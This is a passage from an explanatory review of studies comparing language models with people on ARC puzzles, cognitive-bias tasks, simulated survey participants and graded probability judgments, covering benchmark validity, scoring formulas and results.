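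Of the rules that accompanied correct grids, about 27% of those from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were either wrong or not the intended ones, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Mitchell, who took part in the study, rounds this to models stating the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. 74% were definitely the intended rule, or 91% if these are left out. If all of them were unintended, which is unlikely, people would do no better than o3.

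The model may also not have used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that rule and grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked, but this doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid. When they repeated 48 of the puzzles, all three runs gave the same type of rule in only a little over half the cases, so a single stated rule doesn't show that the model has a fixed strategy.

A more direct test is to replace the digits with punctuation marks. The puzzles stay the same, but accuracy should fall if models exploit the digits. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. But punctuation marks might be harder for a model to process for unrelated reasons. A useful further control would be to keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for.

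Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the puzzles as pictures, it got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid.

### Measuring strategy apart from success

Asking solvers to explain their strategy works only if they are able and willing to do so. Some experiments avoid this problem by inferring the strategy from choices alone. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) applied seven such experiments to 35 language models.

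In one of them, the two-step task, a player looks for treasure over 20 days. Each day the player boards a spaceship for planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and otherwise lands on the other one. There the player trades with one of two aliens and gets either treasure or junk. The chances of getting treasure change over time.

Suppose the ship for X lands on Y by accident, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever worked will board the ship for X again, while one who thinks about the routes will take the ship for Y, because it is more likely to get back to the treasure. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, where "model" means an internal picture of how the task works. People use a mixture of the two.

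To tell the strategies apart, the researcher records how often the player boards the same ship as the day before, depending on what happened that day. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Strategy | Treasure, chosen planet | Junk, chosen planet | Treasure, other planet | Junk, other planet | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model-based | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
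| Equal mixture | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last column is the effect of treasure when the ship landed as planned, minus its effect when it did not. For the model-based player this is (0.8 − 0.4) − (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.8. Coda-Forno and colleagues get the same quantity from a regression:

P(same ship) = β₀ + β₁ × treasure + β₂ × planned + β₃ × treasure × planned

If "treasure" and "planned" are each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, β₃ is the interaction between them. The task is designed so that both strategies earn the same amount of treasure on average, so we use β₃, rather than the total a player earned, to measure how the player was choosing. The total measures the player's success.

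GPT-4 was more model-based than the average person. When the researchers told five models to identify the key principles before answering, the measure more than doubled on average. Planning predicts a high β₃, but a player could also produce one through a simple habit of changing ships after finding treasure on the wrong planet. Coda-Forno and colleagues also acknowledge that no one had shown that a language model's results on these tasks predict its behaviour elsewhere.

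In another CogBench task, the player inflates a balloon, earning more with each pump but losing everything if it bursts. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 model, one of them trained further for conversation, got the same score with opposite approaches to risk, so the score alone did not reveal how they played. Scores can match in this way because a player who never pumps and one who never stops both earn nothing.

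### How many benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Hans's correct answers were a poor measure of arithmetic. In psychologists' terms, the test had low construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the proceedings of six leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2024 and had 29 experts review the 445 articles that introduced a suitable benchmark.

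Of these articles, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 32% compared models with people. Just 16% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment, and two people who independently reviewed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52).

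Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which experimental psychologists would recognise. They advise benchmark designers to test irrelevant skills separately, include reworded versions of items, examine what kinds of errors models make and check for contamination. Their worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Solving a problem takes reading, reasoning and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more cautious about using it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning in general.

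Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025, released more widely in 2026), tries to calculate validity instead of judging it. It starts from the correlations between many models' scores on different tests. If several tests measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should do well on the others. Psychologists have long used such patterns to estimate underlying abilities in people.

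Larger language models tend to do better at everything, so psychologists' usual method finds one dominant "ability" that is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and these influence the scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model fitted the data better, relative to its complexity, than the psychologists' method. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a method computer scientists developed from the relationship between size and performance.

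This is an improvement, but correlations show only that tests have something in common. Hans's results in arithmetic, clock reading and music would have correlated because the same facial expressions helped him with all three, and it took an experimental manipulation to discover this.

### Benchmarks with built-in controls

Benchmarks can include manipulations too. Kosinski's sets of eight stories already do, and the CogBench paper calls its tests a benchmark. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) went further in *ConceptARC at Scale*, writing a program that they used to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has ten test grids that follow the same rule but differ in details such as the arrangement of the objects.

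The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had always either found a puzzle's rule and solved all ten grids or missed the rule and solved none, both figures would have been 63%. If its successes had been spread at random over the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The actual figure of 23% is between these, which suggests that the model often used a rule that worked for only some of the grids.

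Solving all ten is a demanding standard, however. A person who understood every rule but made careless mistakes on 5% of the grids would solve all ten for only about 60% of the puzzles. Results from people would make the 23% easier to interpret.

The generator also let Mondorf and colleagues test the effect of the number of examples. A small network trained only on these puzzles solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles after seeing three examples of each rule. When they retrained it with 24 examples per rule and tested it on the same grids, it solved all ten in 58%. Too few examples had evidently been a large part of the problem.

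Even when a benchmark contains the same items as an experiment, the two differ partly in how they calculate results. If a benchmark averages the altered and unaltered items together, the result doesn't show the effect of the alteration. An experiment reports the difference between responses to the two sets of items, and can do so even when there is no correct answer, as in the disease problem.

Researchers can also revise an experiment when someone proposes a new explanation for its results. A benchmark has to stay the same for a while so that this year's models can be compared with last year's, which means it can control only for the explanations its designers thought of at the start. The researchers who studied infants changed their puppet show each time this happened, and researchers have begun to revise the letter-string experiments in the same way.

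## Do AI models make the same systematic errors as people?

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems from psychology. The model answered six correctly and made typical human mistakes on the other six. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found belief bias in both language models and people. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) found that intuitive errors became more common as OpenAI's models grew, eventually exceeding the human rate, but almost vanished in ChatGPT.

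One of GPT-3's human-like mistakes was on the Linda problem. Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people choose it, and so did GPT-3.

The resemblance was fragile. In another of the twelve problems, the solver sees four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and chooses which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the cards in a different order, it chose A and K, which is neither correct nor the usual mistake. The original problems may also have been in GPT-3's training text. On a separate set of choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed three of the six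 biases that Kahneman and Tversky had documented in people.

### More accurate and less human-like

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but many people say 40 cents, which would make the potato alone cost $1.40.

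The study sorted the answers of 455 people and several models into correct answers, the intuitive wrong answer to each problem, and other errors. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, is the share of a model's answers that would have to change category to match the human split.

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
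| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% | 33% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 58% |

Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT-4, the models stopped making the intuitive error, which raised their accuracy from 5% to 96% but also made them less like people. A model that matched people exactly would score 38% and rank well below ChatGPT-3.5 on a leaderboard.

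GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer much more often than people did, so it did not imitate them well either. An experimenter who checked only whether the bias was present would have missed this difference.

### Sixteen biases in digital twins

Many recent studies use models as simulated participants, asking them to answer as if they were people taking part in a study. A digital twin is a simulated participant that is given data about one real person and answers as that person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, made twins of 2,058 Americans who had answered a long series of surveys. The twins then took 16 classic tests of bias that the same people had taken.

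In 11 of the tests, different people saw different conditions, and in the other five everyone saw all the conditions. Zhang and Ma counted a bias as reproduced if the twins showed the same effect as these 2,058 people, rather than the one in the original publication. They asked the twins each question once and did not ask for written reasoning.

Google's Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the fewest human effects, with 5. Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b each reproduced 6, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 each reproduced 7. The newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so newer models don't always have fewer human biases.

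Some effects were reversed in the models. People are usually more willing to continue with something if they have already spent money on it, even though the money is gone either way. This sunk-cost effect was reversed in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash, so past spending made the other models less willing to continue. That is not rational either, because a rational person would ignore the money already spent.

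Other biases were missing because the models consistently gave the better answer. In probability matching, people guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, even though they would do better by always guessing the most common one. If 70% of the cards in a deck are red, a player who always guesses red is right 70% of the time. A player who guesses red for 70% of the cards and black for the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In Zhang and Ma's data, 30% of people chose the option that maximises correct guesses, while all the models chose it. The models' choice would be marked correct against an answer key, but it didn't match what the other 70% of people chose.

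The models also differed from people on omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting. In a story about a vaccine with a small risk, about 45% of people typically refuse it. Zhang and Ma report that five of the models refused it at rates between 0.2% and 9.4%.

The result on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, is harder to interpret. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. When Zhang and Ma asked AI models about African countries, the anchors had almost no influence. Three of the models gave the correct number, 54, between 93% and 99.95% of the time.

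A person who knew the number would not need to estimate it either, so this test shows that the models knew the answer, not that they resist anchors. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) left the African question out of its totals because models might have seen it in training. On similar questions about other groups of countries, an irrelevant number usually pulled the models' estimates towards it. But that study tested six small, older models, including GPT-2, so the two studies differ in their models as well as their questions.

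Zhang and Ma suggest several reasons why most of the models showed so few human biases. Developers train models to give helpful and correct answers, which may suppress intuitive ones. A model may also tend to produce the most typical continuation of a text. This could explain why the error in the Linda problem was more likely to persist, since Linda's description fits a typical feminist.

They have not tested these explanations, but they propose doing so by comparing a model before and after instruction tuning, by replacing real facts with fictional ones that the model can't recall, and by posing the Linda problem as a probability problem without the description.

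### Beliefs and preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of bias that the count of 16 combines. A bias in beliefs is an error about what is true or likely, such as the common mistake in the Linda problem. A bias in preferences is a pattern of choices that breaks the rules of rational choice, though each choice may be reasonable by itself.

Kahneman and Tversky provided an example of the second kind. Participants imagine that they have been given $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. Most take the certain $500. They then imagine that they have been given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, and most gamble. Both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so their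 preference has reversed for no good reason.

Bini and colleagues asked models from four companies six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. The larger and newer models answered more like people on preferences but more rationally on beliefs. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

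They found the same split in two more realistic tasks. The first was to forecast a series of numbers generated by

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, ε is random noise and ρ measures how strongly each value depends on the one before. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, which means that they expect a high value to be followed by more high values than it really is. The smaller models made the same error, while the larger ones came close to the true ρ. In the second task, the models saw charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. Here the larger models were more like people, because the visually striking parts of a chart influenced their investments more.

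Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human. Zhang and Ma suspect that the same kind of training removes human biases. Both could be right if the people who rate answers reward correct beliefs but also favour choices like their own. Training may also affect beliefs and preferences differently because a belief question has a correct answer, so training for accuracy will tend to correct errors on it, whereas neither choice in Kahneman and Tversky's problem is wrong by itself.

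The evidence for the split is weak, since Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus differ by only three questions. The models are also old. In Zhang and Ma's study of newer models, the sunk-cost effect was usually reversed and none of the DeepSeek models showed a framing effect, although both effects are biases in preferences.

### Does longer reasoning remove the errors?

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking, which slower, deliberate thinking can correct. If a model's written reasoning works like deliberate thinking, more of it should reduce the model's biases.

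Hagendorff and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning by adding or removing it. When they added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3's intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because much of the algebra was wrong. When they told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer, its correct answers fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%. So written reasoning helped, but ChatGPT-4 avoided most of the errors without it.

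Practice on similar problems could explain that. One type of problem says that 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, then asks how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets. GPT-3's accuracy on this type rose from 2% to 92% after two solved examples. The answer is always the number of hours in the question, so a model can get it right by copying that number.

Kraishan studied newer models on problems that don't call for arithmetic. For *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), seven models from four families answered 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and one with a manipulation that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. The models chose an option on a numbered scale, and the score for each scenario was

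s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average control answer) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score is a shift in the human direction. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one point.

Kraishan asked the models for reasoning of up to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote no reasoning when the limit was zero and averaged 437 to 620 tokens at the other settings. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more than 1,000 even when the limit was zero. Kraishan therefore compared the size of the bias with the number of tokens each model actually wrote.

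Bias did not reliably decrease with longer reasoning in any model. Reasoning models were also no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Their shifts were larger by 0.031 on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). Reasoning averaged at most about 3,400 tokens per scenario, so much longer reasoning might still help.

The type of problem is a likely reason for the difference from Hagendorff and colleagues' results. Working through the price of a camera exposes the mistake, but no calculation in a management scenario shows that the anchor should be ignored. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the scenario before answering, anchoring fell slightly in all five anchoring scenarios, by an average of 0.015, which was not quite statistically significant.

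Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that went in the same direction as in people, with an average score of 0.163. It appeared in all seven models, which makes it even less likely that the question about African countries had shown a general resistance to anchors. The framing effect was reversed, at −0.336, so the wording influenced the models in the opposite direction from people. Confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment, which is closely related to the sunk-cost effect, were also reversed in all seven models. These three reversals were not statistically reliable, with only five scenarios for each bias.

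Malberg and colleagues, who created the scenarios, had reported that earlier models' biases ran in the same direction as people's, and Kraishan can't explain why the new results differ. When all seven models reverse the same biases, the cause could be something the models have in common, these particular scenarios, or how they are scored.

### HumanStudy-Bench

Some of the classic effects in these tests may be unreliable in people. To reduce this problem, Liu, Shang and colleagues selected 12 published studies from about 100 candidates and scored only the 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported (*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, 2026). The studies include Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, economic games about trust and sharing, and experiments on how people form impressions of others.

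The resulting platform, HumanStudy-Bench, reconstructs each experiment in text, gives it to simulated participants and runs the original statistical tests on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested 10 models with four kinds of prompt. The first contained only the task, the second included an instruction to act as a participant, the third added details such as age and occupation, and the fourth also added a life story. Each combination of model and prompt produced 6,588 simulated participants.

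The first of the two scores, the Probability Alignment Score (PAS), measures agreement on whether an effect exists. It starts from the Bayes factor Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an effect given the data is

π = Λ / (1 + Λ)

so a Bayes factor of 19 becomes a probability of 0.95. Liu and colleagues calculate this once from the human results (πₕ) and once from the model's (πₘ). The score is the probability that both have an effect or that neither does:

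PAS = πₕπₘ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₘ)

Suppose the human data give an effect a probability of 0.95 and the model's data give it 0.10. The score is then 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. If the human evidence is evenly balanced (0.5), the score is 0.5 whatever the model's result. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) explain in *HumanStudy-Bench*, a technical report on the same platform, that this avoids penalising a model for not copying an inconclusive result. For effects with a direction, they use three possibilities (positive, negative or none), so a strongly reversed effect scores close to zero.

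The second score, the Effect Consistency Score (ECS), measures agreement on the size of effects. In its simplest form it is

ECS = 1 − (average squared difference between model and human effects) / (the average squared difference expected if they were unrelated)

A model that matches every human effect exactly scores 1. If three human effect sizes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a model doubles each to 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, the correlation is perfect but the score is only 0.44. This is because the average squared difference is 0.31, compared with 0.55 expected for unrelated effects.

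Across the 40 combinations of model and prompt, agreement on whether effects exist ranged from 0.359 to 0.589. A quarter of the scores for single tests were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1, so an average near 0.5 does not mean that the evidence was usually ambiguous. In half of the comparisons where the human study had found an effect, the simulated participants showed no effect or the opposite one.

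Agreement on effect size was much worse, ranging from −0.008 to 0.292. Even among effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size. Overestimates were more common, but in one study the simulations typically underestimated the effect. Students had rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves, while the typical gap in the simulations was 0.63 points.

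More detailed prompts did not consistently help. Telling the model to act as a participant improved agreement noticeably on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15. Adding personal details raised the first score by an average of 0.034. Adding a life story then made almost no difference on average, because improvements on 15 hypotheses roughly cancelled out declines on 11. For Gemini 3 Flash, the life story raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.67 on individual judgments but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.20 on economic games.

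Many of the 10 models are small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models may score differently. But in the technical report, larger models did not reliably do better.

### A large replication with better results

Cui, Li and Zhou reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024). They used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 published experiments from psychology and management. It reproduced 76% of 618 main effects (the effects of one manipulation considered alone) and 47% of 138 interactions. The version published in 2025 added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In that version, the models reproduced between 73 and 81% of main effects and between 46 and 63% of interactions.

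*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a similar gap in research on media effects. The AI personas reproduced 76% of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions also replicate less often in studies with people, partly because detecting them takes more participants. So when a model fails to reproduce an interaction, the original finding may be wrong.

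GPT-4's success rates are less impressive given that it also produced a significant effect in 71.6% of the experiments in which people had shown none. An effect in GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that people would show one. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but that is unlikely to explain most of these mismatches. GPT-4 was still clearly good at predicting the direction of effects. It matched 76% of the human main effects, and would have matched only about 36% if it had produced significant effects 71.6% of the time in random directions.

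GPT-4's effects were also often too large, and only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size. One possible reason is that its answers vary less than people's. Researchers commonly calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. A difference of 5 points gives an effect size of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20, but 0.5 if it is 10. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found that low temperatures distort estimates of effect size in this way, by making a model's answers too uniform.

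### Why the verdicts differ

The results range from 5 of 16 biases to 81% of main effects, and differences between models can't fully explain this range. Cui and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 in their published study, where every model reproduced at least 73% of main effects. In Zhang and Ma's study, two later versions of the model reproduced only 7 of the 16 biases, or 44%.

The choice of effects probably explains much of this gap. Zhang and Ma deliberately chose errors, while most manipulations in psychology and management are not designed to mislead anyone. Even a rational participant would show some effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared 11 models with people in nine experiments on business operations, and larger and newer models generally reproduced more of the findings. Nearly all the models reproduced the effect of a product's profit margin on how much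 managers order. Ordering more of a more profitable product is sensible, so a model can reproduce that effect without human bias.

In tasks where people fall short of the best strategy, more capable models can behave less like them. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) describes experiments by Kitadai and colleagues in which simulated participants with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than to people's actual behaviour.

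Results can differ even for a single bias, such as the framing effect. GPT-3 showed the effect in the same direction as people, but Zhang and Ma found none in three DeepSeek models. Kraishan found a reversed effect in all seven models, while the simulated participants in HumanStudy-Bench often chose the certain option under both wordings. These studies used different problems as well as different models, so they alone don't show whether framing effects disappeared as models improved.

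Prompts can also strengthen or weaken a bias. In Bini and colleagues' study, telling models to think like a rational investor made their answers modestly more rational. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models instructions intended to counter several kinds of bias. Without them, the models picked the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. The instructions greatly reduced this preference but made biases in judgment slightly worse.

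Finally, whether a model appears to make the same errors as people depends on how the comparison is scored. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. Three models then gave ratings for the same participants and headlines. The label significantly changed the ratings of the people and of all three models, so by that criterion every model reproduced the effect. But the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in those of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. A researcher who relied on the Llama model would correctly conclude that credibility labels influence people, but would greatly overestimate how much.

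## Do AI models give graded judgments as people do?

People often have to judge things they can't know for certain, such as how long a man of 60 will live. Nobody can write an answer key for that question, but some guesses are better than others, and a set of guesses can show what people believe about the world. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, collected such guesses from 350 students. For example, students predicted the total earnings of a film that had made $10 million so far and the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes.

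Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared these predictions with the best possible ones according to Bayes's rule:

p(total | t) ∝ p(t | total) × p(total)

Here t is the amount so far, ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(total) is the prior, meaning how common each total is. If we are equally likely to come across the film or the man at any point, p(t | total) is 1/total. The best guess is the median of the resulting distribution, because the true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

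Different priors lead to very different guesses. American life spans cluster around 75 years, so about 75 is a good guess for the age at which a man now 18, 39 or 51 will die. Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. If the prior is proportional to total^(−γ) and a film has taken t so far, the median prediction for its total is t × 2^(1/γ), so the best guess is always the same multiple of t. For real films the multiple is about 1.5, which turns $6 million into $9 million and $40 million into $60 million. This rule doesn't suit life spans, because it would predict that a girl of 10 will die at 15.

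The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the best ones for life spans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives. Their predictions for pharaohs' reigns had the right pattern but were too high. When the researchers asked another 35 students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which is also too long. With that belief as the prior, Bayes's rule gave predictions close to those of the first students. The students' error apparently came from a wrong belief about pharaohs, not from bad reasoning.

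Bayes's rule requires a degree of belief in every possible life span, not just the most likely one. A study that recorded only whether each guess was right would not have shown this. But each student made only one prediction of each kind, so the close match to the rule holds for the group and not necessarily for any one student.

### What a rating of 50 means

A person can be completely sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same person might give a 50% chance that one unfamiliar river is longer than another because they have no idea which is longer. The coin answer is a graded judgment held with confidence, and reading more about coins wouldn't change it. The river answer reflects uncertainty, so it would change if the person looked up the lengths.

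Ying and colleagues' slider study separated judgments from confidence in them by asking for confidence on its own scale. Most studies of models record only the judgment, then look at how much it varies between people or between runs. That variation is a third quantity, since 30 people can all answer 50 or can split between 0 and 100.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

To compare a model's answers with a spread of human answers, a researcher needs a response distribution from the model. One way to get it is to read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of each possible answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this with asking the model directly. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Asking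 the model which word is likely to come next also tests whether it can report what it has learned. In six models from Google and OpenAI, reading the probabilities generally gave results as good as asking or better. The two methods agreed less as the question became less like predicting the next word. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

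Token probabilities are often unavailable. OpenAI, for example, withdrew access to many of them for one of its models. They are also hard to use for answers longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that computing a distribution over 300 airport codes would take 300 to 900 runs of the model. For a reasoning model, the probabilities immediately after the question don't describe the answers it gives after writing out its reasoning.

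Repeated sampling avoids that last problem because it records the answers a model gives. But it needs many runs to pick up rare answers, and the runs are often nearly identical. Wu and colleagues ran 50 models ten times on each question and found the answers sharply peaked. To compare models with the full spread of human answers, they used the third method, asking a model once for the percentage of people who would choose each option.

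The percentages a model states are usually closer to people's answers than its sampled answers are. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found this for most general-purpose models, but not for Centaur, a model trained on records of human choices. Centaur ranked second when sampled and last when asked for percentages. However, a model that can describe how a group would answer may not answer that way itself. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to answer the World Values Survey as a typical member of a given country. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability.

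The same study used entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread, with higher values meaning a more even spread. The average was 0.77 for people, between 0.17 and 0.51 for token probabilities, and between 0.83 and 0.87 for stated percentages. The stated percentages were slightly more even than people's answers, which can produce a good score by accident. For example, the model OLMo had seen almost no Mongolian text, yet Mongolia was the second-best match for its stated percentages among 66 countries and regions. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options.

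### Wasserstein distance

Suppose five people rate the likelihood of an event at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, and a model says 50 five times. Both averages are 50, so a comparison of averages would show a perfect match. Wasserstein distance also takes account of the spread. It is the smallest average distance by which one set of ratings has to move to become the other. For two sets of n ratings, we sort both from lowest to highest, pair them in order and average the differences:

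W = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + ... + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

In the example this is (30 + 10 + 0 + 10 + 30) / 5 = 16.

A second model that gave 36, 56, 66, 76 and 96 would also be at a distance of 16 from people. Its spread would match people's exactly, but every rating would be 16 points too high. A researcher therefore has to look at the averages and the spread separately to know what went wrong.

The distance also needs a baseline, since even another group of people would not match the first exactly. If five new people gave 30, 45, 50, 65 and 70, their distance from the first five would be 6. A model that always gives the same number would have a distance of at least 16 in this example, whatever the number.

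### ProbCOPA

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, used this measure to compare people with reasoning models. They started from COPA, an older benchmark in which the solver reads a sentence and picks the more likely of two results. For example, after "A drought occurred in the region", the options are that the crops perished and that the water became contaminated. They drew 105 of these problems at random and split each into two, so that people rated each result by itself. They called the resulting set of 210 inferences ProbCOPA.

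The researchers recruited 328 native English speakers, who rated each result on a slider from 0 to 100. A guide below the slider explained the numbers, with 16 to 34 meaning "unlikely" and 50 meaning a "totally even chance". Participants first practised on five examples with feedback. After the researchers removed people who failed more than one attention check, each inference had 25 to 30 ratings.

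People's ratings bunched at the bottom, middle and top of the scale, but many fell in between. For single inferences, a statistical test found no sign that people split into two camps, although with fewer than 30 ratings per inference it could easily miss a small camp. People disagreed most about inferences with a median rating near the middle, and they never agreed that an inference was a toss-up. They also tended to take longer over the inferences they disagreed about, so the disagreement was probably not just careless clicking.

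As a baseline, 30 new people rated 30 of the inferences. The average ratings from the two groups had a correlation of 0.98.

The eight models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.6 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, all released in 2025. Each received the same guide to the scale and rated every inference 30 times.

The models' median ratings were close to people's for results that people considered very likely or very unlikely. The medians diverged in the middle of the scale because the models rarely gave middling ratings. GPT-5 gave them most often, but even it mostly avoided the very middle. The new group of people, by contrast, reproduced the first group's medians across the whole scale.

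The Wasserstein distances between models and people were also largest for middling inferences, but people's own ratings were most spread out there. A model that always gave a single number for each inference would therefore be furthest from people on the middling ones, even if that number was exactly the human median. The comparison of medians doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the models' judgments differ from people's.

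The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3's ratings varied less on all 210 inferences, and the other models' ratings varied less on nearly all of them.

COPA is old, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that its sentences are probably in the models' training data. They doubt that this matters much, since rating one result is a different task from choosing between two. But COPA's answer key marks one result in each pair as the right choice, and a model that had learned the key might well rate that result too high and the other too low.

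### Considering alternatives without changing the answer

The lack of middling ratings is surprising because the models usually mentioned other things that might have happened before they answered. The researchers read 100 samples of written reasoning and found such alternatives in 90. One inference was that the owner of a bicycle with a flat tyre would pump it up. Kimi K2 wrote that the owner might instead replace the tube, take the bicycle to a shop or do nothing.

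Most models also wrote longer reasoning about inferences that people disagreed on. The correlation was 0.50 for Gemini 3 but only 0.14 for GLM-4.6. Reasoning length correlated less with how long people took, at most 0.25. Even the stronger link doesn't show that models and people reason alike, because an inference with many possible outcomes gives anyone more to write about.

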